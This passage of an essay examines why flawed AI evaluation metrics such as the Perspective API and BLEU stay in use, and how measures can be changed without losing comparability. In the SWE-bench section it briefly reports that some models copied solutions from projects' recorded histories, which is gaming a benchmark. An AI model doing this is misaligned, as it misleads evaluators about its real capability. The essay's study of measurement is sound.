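The model leaves out the option of reporting both measures. A researcher who does this while everyone else uses the old one gets 5 from the new measure and 6 from all the comparisons, for a total of 11 minus the extra effort. That beats 8 as long as the extra effort is less than 3. Running a second automatic metric on texts that an AI model has already written usually takes little effort, so the need for comparison can't by itself explain why so many papers report only the old metric.

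It also leaves out competition between new measures. Suppose 40% of researchers have left the old measure but are spread evenly over eight new ones. Each new measure then has 5% of researchers and is worth 5.3, while the old one is still worth 5.6. If the same 40% had agreed on one new measure, it would be worth 7.4.

Some users of a metric also have much more influence than others. The coordination problem is a much better excuse for a student with one new method, who needs other people's scores for comparison, than for a suite like HELM, which scored every model itself and so did not need them.

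Finally, in the model everyone knows what the measures are worth. In practice, researchers may not know that the new one is worth 5 until someone tests it. They may also overestimate the benefit of comparison, as some users of the Perspective API, which was retrained without notice, probably did. The payoffs include only researchers' gains and losses, but a company that chooses a chatbot by its toxicity score also loses if the score is wrong.

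### How the Perspective API spread

*Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers and shows that use of the tool has spread well beyond newspaper comments. Of these papers, 61 used the API to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discourse. The rest tested or criticised it. These counts are approximate, because one author sorted the papers by hand and a language model given the same excerpts agreed on the type of use only 80.3% of the time. The author rechecked the disagreements and changed three labels.

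The paper gives several reasons why the API spread, starting with timing. The tool came out in 2017, when online abuse was a growing public concern and Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Users could send it a sentence without any preparation and get a single number. Jigsaw also published more documentation than most companies do for commercial tools and released datasets that other researchers built on.

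According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the popularity of Perspective API became self-sustaining. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM built in the API, which made it a common reference point, and the prospect of comparable results drew in more users. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later ones more likely, whether or not they were the best. In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman called scoring RealToxicityPrompts with the API "the standard evaluation technique for toxicity in LLMs" and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users.

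The evidence that use of Perspective API sustains itself is thin. *Bye Bye Perspective API* calls this evidence qualitative, based on the literature search and several kinds of evidence that point the same way. The survey counted papers, and researchers were not asked why they chose the tool. The counts would be similar if everyone had independently picked the best free classifier, and the API did outperform academic models on ordinary tweets. Looking at a field where researchers had better metrics but did not use them helps separate the two explanations.

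### BLEU and its 108 rivals

In machine translation, for example, the standard metric is BLEU, which dates from 2002. It counts how many of the word sequences in a machine's translation also appear in a human translation of the same text, and it lowers the score if the machine's version is too short. A good translation that uses different words therefore scores badly.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers that compared translation systems and appeared at leading conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. The share relying on BLEU alone rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics shown to agree better than BLEU with human judgements, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation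 paper at these conferences other than the one that proposed them.

The choice of metric could change which system won. In a 2020 contest for translating Japanese news into English, BLEU scored one system 1.1 points higher than a system from Tohoku University and its partners. Most papers would treat a gap of that size as a real improvement. But human raters ranked the Tohoku system first, and so did chrF, a newer metric that compares sequences of characters, although the margin on chrF was not statistically significant.

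Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU to keep their results comparable with earlier work, or because they felt they knew what a difference of one BLEU point meant. But many of the scores were not comparable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers Marie and colleagues reviewed compared their scores with ones copied from other papers, often without knowing how the other team had prepared its text. When they scored the Tohoku system's translations using different common ways of handling capital letters, punctuation and word boundaries, the BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, a spread twice as large as the gap that decided the contest.

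BLEU's survival is better evidence of a trap than the toxicity survey, because alternatives existed and some, including chrF, took as little computation to run and were easier to reproduce. It also fits the example of the eight competing measures, since 108 new metrics can hardly all become the next standard. But it doesn't fit a simple coordination explanation, because researchers could have added chrF to a table of BLEU scores with almost no extra work. Most of them didn't, so habit or a lack of interest in measurement must explain part of why BLEU survived.

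Experts have since become blunter. Kocmi and colleagues wrote "Do not use BLEU" in 2021, arguing that it was inferior and overused, as *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) recounts. The 2022 report on the field's annual comparison of metrics, cited in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), has "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. But BLEU was still the most used metric in the 110 papers from 2023 that Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues examined in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024). Those papers covered programs that write text, including summaries, dialogue and translations.

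In translation itself, researchers seem to be adding newer metrics while keeping BLEU. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, says that virtually all papers used BLEU as their main metric until recently, and that the organisers of the annual contests have begun to recommend newer metrics alongside it. The thesis also defends BLEU, arguing that it reliably detects poor translations and large improvements and has a long record of results. That defence is reasonable for large differences, but it doesn't cover a contest decided by 1.1 points.

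### Cost and access

Automatic metrics cost far less than human evaluators. BLEU costs almost nothing to run once a reference translation exists, and the Perspective API was free. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who build or study text-writing systems and surveyed 61. Half of those surveyed listed expert annotators among the three resources that most constrained their evaluations, and 37% listed the cost of crowdworkers.

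Cost explains why researchers prefer a program to human raters, but it explains much less about which program they choose, since chrF and the toxicity classifier Detoxify are also free. Convenience probably mattered more than price for the API, which researchers could use without downloading a model or owning a graphics processor.

People also reuse existing metrics. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 57% said they always or often used metrics developed for a different task. The Perspective API, for example, was used on news comments before it was used on language models.

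### What reviewers ask for

Researchers have to get their papers past reviewers, who know the old metric and want to compare the new result with published ones. Marie and colleagues cite a 2017 reviewer who was "rather suspicious" because a paper reported a different metric instead of BLEU. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes complaints that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset" as common feedback, and argues that authors learn to make safe choices. Its team checked papers with more than 500 citations that tried to improve general-purpose language models, and all of them had used GLUE, a popular set of language tests.

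In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of respondents, and 90% of the academics, said reporting results in a paper was one of their goals for evaluation. Overall, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations, as did 67% of the academics. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people sometimes include a metric mainly because the older systems they want to compare against were scored with it. An interviewee who worked on toxicity and bias said reviewers cared how many benchmarks a model had been run on, not whether it was more biased than others.

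None of this measures how often reviewers insist on a flawed metric. The review is a single case, and Zhou and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and social media, so their percentages may not hold for the field. But if adding BLEU takes a few minutes and leaving it out might get their paper rejected, authors will add it even if they think the risk is small.

Many authors may not weigh their choice of metric. Schmidtová and colleagues found no stated reason for 76.9% of the metric uses they recorded. For another 10.3%, the authors said they were following previous work. Authors justified a metric by its agreement with human judgements in only five of more than 600 cases.

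Some researchers who use a criticised metric don't think it is bad. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, half of the respondents agreed that automatic metrics were a reliable way to assess such systems. No special incentive is needed to explain why these respondents would use them.

### Credit for building instruments

*Bye Bye Perspective API* argues that nobody built a proper alternative to the API because researchers regard such work as a service to others and give it little credit. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes careful dataset work as less valued than work on new algorithms. A person who spends two years checking a toxicity classifier against human judgements in ten languages may get one paper out of it.

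Researchers seem to have plenty of reason to invent measures. In addition to the 108 translation metrics, Schmidtová and colleagues' survey of 110 papers found 76 new metrics, though the papers named and proposed only eight of these for future use. Researchers seem to get little reward for testing someone else's metric, maintaining it and persuading others to adopt it. Giving more credit only for new metrics could make the coordination problem worse by adding more competing metrics.

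### Institutional prestige

Association with famous institutions can make a measure credible before anyone has validated it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* argues that this happened with the Perspective API, which came from Google's Jigsaw, grew out of work with Wikimedia (the foundation that runs Wikipedia), and had The New York Times as an early user.

Koch and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in datasets, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to the data they used. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The reason could be prestige, or it could be that large companies and rich universities can afford to build big datasets and may have access to data that others can't get, such as logs from self-driving cars. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

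Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a dataset will be widely used, either. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined datasets in education research and found that two winners of a prize from one of the field's conferences appeared in six papers each, while another winner appeared in only one.

### Developers who score well

A developer whose models do well on a metric has a reason to want it kept. According to Tech Brew, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used the Perspective API to evaluate their models and to reduce harmful training data. A developer that had filtered its data with the API would lose part of its advantage if a suite switched to a classifier with different weaknesses.

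A standard test can also favour one kind of model without anyone intending it. *The Benchmark Lottery* points out that seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Researchers who built on Transformers then had little reason to ask for other tasks.

The evidence that such interests keep flawed metrics in use is weak, at least for toxicity. No published evidence shows that a developer pressed a suite's maintainers to keep the API. Cohere's case even points the other way, since its models did well on HELM's toxicity test and its own researchers showed that the test's rankings were unstable.

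Requiring everyone to report the same metric, even a flawed one, also keeps researchers from picking one that their own method wins on. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes research on recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), which has no common test. Researchers in this field choose their own datasets and metrics, and in one case the same methods ranked differently when the metric changed. Developers can still train their models to do well on a required metric, however.

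### Why outsiders want a common number

People outside the research also push for shared measures. Koch and colleagues note that government funders introduced benchmarks to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding and interest fell sharply. The funders wanted a better way to judge the results of their grants.

The historian Theodore Porter described this kind of demand in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials and experts turn to strict rules of calculation when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, made its cost-benefit analysis increasingly formal in the twentieth century while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its dams and canals. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their elite position was secure enough that they could rely more on their own judgement.

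*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines how people express different qualities on one common scale, such as a price or a school ranking. Commensuration lets people compare things they know little about because it discards most of the details. A toxicity rate, for example, counts a swear word and a death threat as one toxic text each.

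None of these three wrote about AI benchmarks, but their arguments apply well to them. A minister or a customer can't read hundreds of thousands of model outputs, but they can check that a suite applied one rule to every model, without having to trust the researchers' judgment. A bad classifier allows this check just as well as a good one. A panel of experts might judge toxicity better and still satisfy outsiders less, because outsiders would have to trust the panel.

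This explains why a suite needs some fixed rule, but not why an old rule would be better than a new one. Keeping the old rule may still help if outsiders are suspicious, because maintainers who change a metric after seeing the results can look as if they are favouring somebody. They can reduce that suspicion by announcing the change before they score any models.

### Other benchmarks and datasets

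AI researchers often do too little to check their measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even counting papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than others. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

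These figures describe benchmarks at birth, so they can't show that people keep bad ones. They do show that a flaw can easily get into a benchmark unnoticed, and other researchers may then inherit it. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks. (A later passage puts reuse from earlier benchmarks or human exams at 38.2%. A combined figure can't be smaller than one of its parts, and the results section gives 38.2% for exams and other existing sources, so 42.6% is probably the right figure for benchmarks.)

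Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated such reuse became between 2015 and 2020. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers on a task use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, and they used a statistical model to estimate that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 over the period. In more than half of the research communities, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for another task. Those communities were mostly creating their own datasets too, but using them less.

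Research on language was a partial exception, since concentration rose less there and half of its communities borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time. Even so, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular tenth of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together.

Later work suggests that reuse remains normal. Besides the 42.6% that Bean and colleagues reported, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* found that 67.4% of the 172 datasets it examined came from an earlier publication. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes the editor of a leading journal objecting as early as 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

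Reusing a dataset is different from keeping a flawed measure, since a dataset may be popular because it is good. Koch and colleagues also point out that a field has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is valid. BLEU is the clearest example here of researchers still relying on a measure after others had published better ones. The dataset studies show only that the conditions for this are common.

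### Reasons to use a measure and reasons to trust it

Researchers use a toxicity classifier because it is free and fast, reviewers ask for it, a famous company backs it, and it gives outsiders one number for every model. These reasons explain why people use the classifier, but they aren't evidence that it is any good, because they would also hold for one that returned random scores if everyone had adopted it.

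Other reasons for using a metric would no longer apply if its scores were random, because random scores would not agree with human raters or rise when a model received a toxic prompt. Schmidtová and colleagues found only five cases in which authors cited agreement with human raters as a reason.

A table of random scores would look just as comparable as any other, so comparability is not a reason to trust a measure.

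Cost and popularity can matter indirectly, because a metric that costs less to run lets researchers score more texts, and a popular one gets more testing. But BLEU stayed popular even after tests favoured its rivals, so a metric's popularity is a poor guide to how well it did in tests.

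## How to change a measure and keep the comparison

Researchers can often find out, or at least estimate, what earlier models would have scored on a new metric, and doing so may take little work. Many defences of a flawed metric assume that replacing it makes all the earlier scores useless for comparison, but that is true only if nobody can make such an estimate.

### Scoring the old outputs again

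Running the models is the expensive part of a toxicity test, and a new classifier changes only the scoring. Because HELM published its models' outputs, anyone can rescore all of them with the same version of another classifier and compare the models on the new scores. Pozzobon and colleagues did this in 2023 with a newer version of the Perspective API.

Rescoring is the best remedy where it is possible, because the new scores don't depend on the old ones. The suite's maintainers also have to rescore anything else they used the old classifier to decide, such as which prompts count as toxic. The other drawbacks are that they have to pay for some storage and computing, and that some papers will keep quoting the old figures.

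Rescoring requires the models' outputs, though, and many developers publish only their scores. It also doesn't help when the new measure needs text that a model never generated. If a suite's maintainers want to go from five continuations per prompt to 25, they can collect 20 more from any model that is still available, but not from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

Comparisons are harder still to preserve in tests where a model acts. An AI agent fixing a bug runs a command, reads the result and then decides what to do next, so a change in its tools can change everything it does afterwards. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group, which tracks AI progress, changed its own runs of this bug-fixing test. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools, the computing environment and the limits on how much text a model may process, and scores rose significantly. Stored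 outputs could not show what an older model would have done with better tools, so Epoch AI reran the key models. Its default graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

### Translating old scores into new ones

If a model's outputs are lost but its old score is still available, linking can estimate its score on the new metric. This requires a group of other models with scores on both metrics.

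1. Score the outputs of as many models as possible with both metrics.
2. For each metric, calculate the mean of the models' scores and their spread (the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical model lies from the mean).
3. Work out how many spreads the lost model's old score lies above or below the old mean.
4. Take the new score that lies the same number of new spreads from the new mean.

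If the old metric has mean *M*₁ and spread *S*₁, and the new one has mean *M*₂ and spread *S*₂, an old score *x* becomes

*y* = *M*₂ + (*S*₂ / *S*₁) × (*x* − *M*₁).

Suppose the models' toxicity scores have a mean of 6% and a spread of 3 points under the old classifier, and a mean of 2% and a spread of 1 point under the new one. A lost model with an old score of 9% is one spread above the old mean, so its score in the new table should be one spread above the new mean, or about 3%.

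The formula gives an answer for any two sets of numbers, even unrelated ones, so the first thing to check is how well the two metrics agree on the models that have both scores. If their correlation is *r*, the typical error of a translated score is *S*₂ × √(2(1 − *r*)). In the example, that is about 0.45 points at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5 it is a full point, the same as the error from guessing 2% for every model.

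Even a high correlation does not justify linking two metrics unless both are meant to measure the same construct. HELM's toxicity score and the later HELM Safety scores might agree closely on a particular set of models, because developers who are careful about one problem are often careful about the other. But a developer could train a model to stop swearing without making it any less likely to explain how to build a bomb. Its toxicity score would fall, and the linking formula would wrongly convert this into a better safety score.

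Linking can also fail between two classifiers that both measure toxicity, if the old one made different errors on different models. Suppose two models are each toxic 2% of the time, but one was trained on data filtered with the old classifier. In an earlier example, the old classifier put the unfiltered model at 3.56% and the filtered one at 2.18%. The linking formula uses only these old scores, so it will always translate them into two different numbers and preserve the filtered model's undeserved lead. Rescoring the outputs with an accurate new classifier would give both models 2%. Linking is therefore a poor substitute for rescoring when the outputs survive, though it can help when they are gone.

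### Linking many benchmarks at once

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a more elaborate kind of linking to follow AI progress over several years. Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years or even months, so old and new models often have no test in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They put every model and every benchmark on one scale by assuming that a model's expected score is

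*σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 when capability matches difficulty.

This example links three models, with *α* set to 1 for simplicity. Model A scores 27% on an old benchmark. Model B scores 50% on it and 27% on a newer one. Model C scores 50% on the newer one, but nobody ran it on the old one. On this curve, the step from 27% to 50% is one unit. B is therefore one unit more capable than A, and the newer benchmark is one unit harder than the old one. C must be one unit above B and two above A, and it would probably have scored about 73% on the old benchmark.

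The comparison depends on B, the only model with both scores. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Fitting the formula takes a computer a few seconds, so nearly all the work is in running enough models on both the old and new tests.

Expected scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fixes both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a position relative to those two, with a range of uncertainty.

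The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves interpreting pictures. The scale also has the faults of the benchmarks it is built from, including wrong answer keys. The method still works reasonably well because most capability scores rise and fall together. Toxicity would not fit on the scale, since HELM found almost no correlation between toxicity and accuracy.

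### Using human labels as the common standard

Linking converts one classifier's scores into another's, which still contain errors. With human labels, a suite's maintainers can instead correct both classifiers' scores. They can use the same formula that turned a measured rate of 3.56% into a true rate of 2% for a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose they switch to a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, which reports 2.29% for the same texts. Without correction, toxicity would appear to have fallen by more than a third, but the corrected rate is (0.0229 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), which is again 2%.

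At HELM's rate of $15 an hour, having three people rate each text for 20 seconds costs about $250 per 1,000 texts. Error rates may differ between models, and labelling 1,000 texts for each of the 30 models would cost $7,500, about a fifth of HELM's fees for commercial models. This is affordable, but the estimate is still imprecise. A sample of 1,000 texts leaves an uncertainty of about 0.9 percentage points either way in the specificity, so the corrected 2% could be anything from about 0.9% to 3.1%. That is enough to tell a model with a rate of 2% from one with a rate of 10%, but not to rank models whose rates differ by one percentage point.

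The labels stay useful after the classifier that prompted them is replaced. The maintainers can test each new classifier on the same labelled texts, and they need new labels only for texts from new models. Raters in 2030 may have different ideas about what is rude, so new raters should also judge a sample of the old texts to check for such changes.

### The reading test that changed in 1986

A well-known maxim against changing a measure comes from school testing. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils, and its reading results go back to 1971. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparent substantial fall in reading performance among 9- and 17-year-olds in 1986, alongside a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. The company that ran the test delayed the results by more than five months while it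 looked for an explanation.

The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, and most of them blamed the test. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that pupils had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more background questions. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers. Because the test and the teaching had both changed, the scores alone could not settle the disagreement.

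NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. The new analysis found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. It attributed the much steeper drop in the original results mainly to pupils having met the old questions in a different context. The analysts' report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that NAEP officials still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of the trend.

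Taken alone, the maxim supports keeping a flawed metric, but it came with a recommendation for how to change the test: use new questions for long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments. Each new question then overlaps with the old ones before any trend depends on it. The case also shows that a measure can change even when the questions stay the same. Researchers who kept using RealToxicityPrompts while Jigsaw retrained the classifier had a similar problem.

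Zwick (1992) describes NAEP's dilemma as how to measure change while keeping up with advances in the curriculum and in testing. NAEP ended up running two programmes. One preserved comparisons with the early 1970s, while the other tested newer content and started its own trends in the early 1990s. Their trends don't quite match over the years that both cover. Running both is expensive, because it means testing two sets of pupils, and it leaves the public with two answers, though each has a clear meaning.

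### Two poverty rates

The US government also kept an old measure and added a new one. Since the 1960s, it has counted a family as poor if the family's cash income before tax is below a set threshold. The threshold began as three times the cost of a basic diet and has risen with prices. This measure ignores food aid and tax credits, so the government can spend billions on either without changing the official poverty rate. Since 2011, the Census Bureau has also published a supplemental measure, which counts these benefits, subtracts taxes and necessary expenses, and adjusts for differences in housing costs.

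The two rates can change very differently. By the bureau's figures, the official rate went from 11.6% in 2021 to 11.5% in 2022, while the supplemental rate rose from 7.8% to 12.4%, largely because pandemic payments and larger tax credits had ended. Someone who saw only the official series would have missed that increase, although the series is still good for comparing cash incomes with those of earlier decades.

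A benchmark suite could do the same by printing two toxicity columns for a few years. The American example shows two drawbacks. Politicians can quote whichever rate suits them, and the older measure is still the official one more than a decade later. A suite's maintainers could avoid the second problem by announcing at the start when the old column will end.

### Compulsory questionnaires for depression and anxiety

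Mental health researchers have argued over whether anyone should impose a common measure. In July 2020, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, announced that researchers they funded to study depression or anxiety would have to use four specific questionnaires. These included the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7, which asks about seven symptoms of anxiety.

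The funders had a real problem to solve, because results measured on different scales are difficult to pool and much of the work goes to waste. Krause, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability*, note that researchers have developed more than 280 scales for detecting symptoms of depression. In 30 trials of treatments for depressed adolescents, researchers used 19 different scales.

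Patalay and Fried, in *Prescribing measures*, agreed that a standard would have benefits but thought that this one could do harm. The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire that was designed for screening, not for tracking patients during treatment. It covers nine symptoms, while common depression scales together cover more than 50. Funders and journals might treat good studies that used other scales as second-rate. Some long-running studies might switch to the required questionnaires to secure funding, which would make their new results hard to compare with their earlier ones.

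Their other objection also applies to benchmarks. Suppose two trials use the same questionnaire and both find that a treatment works. That finding may depend on the questionnaire, perhaps because the questionnaire leaves out the problems that the treatment makes worse. Nothing in either trial would reveal this. If the trials had used different questionnaires and disagreed, the researchers would at least have known that something was wrong. Similarly, when one classifier produces every score in a column of a suite, its mistakes can look like a consistent finding.

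Krause and colleagues were hardly neutral, since all of them had worked on projects to establish common measures. But they conceded that these projects often recommend scales that are merely "good enough", and they showed how little testing a standard scale may have had. The scale that researchers use most in trials for adolescent depression had only six relevant studies behind it, and none tested measurement invariance. They defended common scales as a minimum to which researchers can add others, and argued that a field has to start somewhere and revise its choice later.

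Revising a fixed questionnaire can break comparisons with earlier results, so Krause and colleagues recommended moving to item banks, large collections of questions that researchers have already placed on a common scale. People who answer different questions from a bank still get comparable scores, and linking tables can translate scores from the old questionnaires. Few researchers in child and adolescent mental health have adopted PROMIS, an existing item bank. It needs continuing funding, and its personalised tests require a computer.

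Both sides could accept a common measure used alongside others. Patalay and Fried doubted that this would always work in practice, because patients have limited time and patience for questionnaires. That is a serious obstacle in a clinic, but it hardly applies to a benchmark, where more classifiers can score text that a model has already written.

### Versions, audits and retirement in AI benchmarks

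Some AI benchmarks already have the kind of record-keeping that the Perspective API lacked. Contributors to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness record the date, a description and a link to the change for every new version of a test. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, numbers the versions of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends both as examples for whoever replaces the API.

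Epoch AI's version numbers for SWE-bench Verified also show which results readers can compare. The upgrade that raised scores in February 2026 became version 2.0.0. The next three changes, which Epoch AI did not expect to affect existing scores, became 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3. Keeping such records takes little effort. The main risk is that users will later spread across so many versions that few results share one. Krause and colleagues expected the same problem if researchers could freely adapt questionnaires on a shared website.

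Versioning can't fix a benchmark whose content is no longer sound. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model passes a task if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop too. Others can still run the benchmark, although some people describe it as retired. Epoch AI still publishes results, under the label "Flawed".

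OpenAI gave two reasons. First, its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a correct fix would fail unless the model happened to choose that name. Second, models had seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

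The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve these tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to compare the leading models.

The two flaws were also worse together. On its own, a test that requires an unstated function name is a shared error, because it fails every model that doesn't happen to use that name. But a model trained on the original fix may reproduce it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on memorised text from the relevant release notes. Contamination turned a shared error into a differential one that favoured models trained on more of the answers. Linking would not have helped, since the translated scores would have kept that advantage.

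The replacement that OpenAI had recommended in February, a similar test called SWE-bench Pro, also had flaws. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

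This case supports HELM's caution about untested replacements, but it hardly shows that OpenAI should have kept the old test. The February announcement reported a check of SWE-bench Pro for contamination, but no audit of its tasks like the one that had just revealed problems in SWE-bench Verified. An audit before the recommendation might have found the problem with SWE-bench Pro five months earlier.

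Maintainers can sometimes repair a benchmark without losing the old results. If they have stored which tasks each model solved, they can drop the flawed tasks and recalculate every score. For example, if 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, a model that solved 400 tasks, including 20 flawed ones, would go from 80% to 91% (380 of 418). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes something close to this as a general rule, under which every leaderboard would publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

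Auditing the tasks takes far more work than recalculating the scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit, for a total of more than 800 reviews. The choice of tasks to audit can also bias the comparison. OpenAI picked tasks that its own o3 often failed, so dropping the flawed ones would tend to raise o3's score more than the score of a rival that failed on different tasks. An audit of randomly chosen tasks, or of tasks that any leading model failed, would be fairer.

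### Preparing for the end of the Perspective API

Once the Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to score new text with it, so researchers who want to link it to a successor will need existing Perspective scores for texts that the successor can also score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides a large archive of these scores, collected between May and August 2026. It covers 5,897,618 texts from 77 datasets, with scores for toxicity, insults, threats and the API's other main categories. The API doesn't disclose which version of the model is running, so the archive records the time of each query.

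Anyone can now run a new classifier on the same texts and see how its scores relate to the API's. The archive contains only scores and record numbers, for privacy and copyright reasons, so users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Nearly a third of the records are comments from news sites, and a relationship between scores that holds for those comments may not hold for text by language models. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, but HELM's stored outputs are not among the 77 datasets.

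HELM's outputs should be rescored one last time before Perspective API closes. The published scores appear to mix several versions of the API, and scoring every output within a few days would give a consistent set to link with a successor. Only people who already have access can do this, since the API stopped taking new access requests in February 2026.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* also sets out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would run themselves.

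| Requirement | What the maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each release a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, and under what conditions |
| Context | Let the tool consider who is speaking, about whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree about a text |
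| Languages | Test the tool in each language and publish the results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, outside any company's control, and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, its training data and the labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
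| Accountability | Have independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changes as a result |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

Reproducibility and independence would do most to protect comparisons. Reproducibility would let researchers keep running an old version for as long as they liked, and independence would stop developers from filtering their training data with the same tool that later grades their models. The requirements on context and uncertainty would make scores more valid but also change what they mean. It would therefore be questionable to link a score that reflects disagreement among readers to the API's score.

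According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which it learned from its training data. OpenAI may change the model behind its free moderation tool without changing the tool's name, as happened with the Perspective API. Users of models like Llama Guard define unsafe content in a prompt, and people seldom track versions of their prompts.

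A tool that met all ten would be expensive. Its maintainers would have to keep revalidating it as language changes, usually long after a research grant had ended. Scoring texts in context also means storing more personal information about the people who wrote them. *Bye Bye Perspective API* gives no estimate of the total cost.

A much easier step would be for Jigsaw to hand over what it already has. Meta did this in 2022, when it transferred its benchmarking platform Dynabench to MLCommons instead of closing it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* asks Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language and its labelling instructions. With the models, researchers could run the old classifier beside any new one, on any text, for as long as they wanted. Jigsaw's closing notice doesn't mention such a release.
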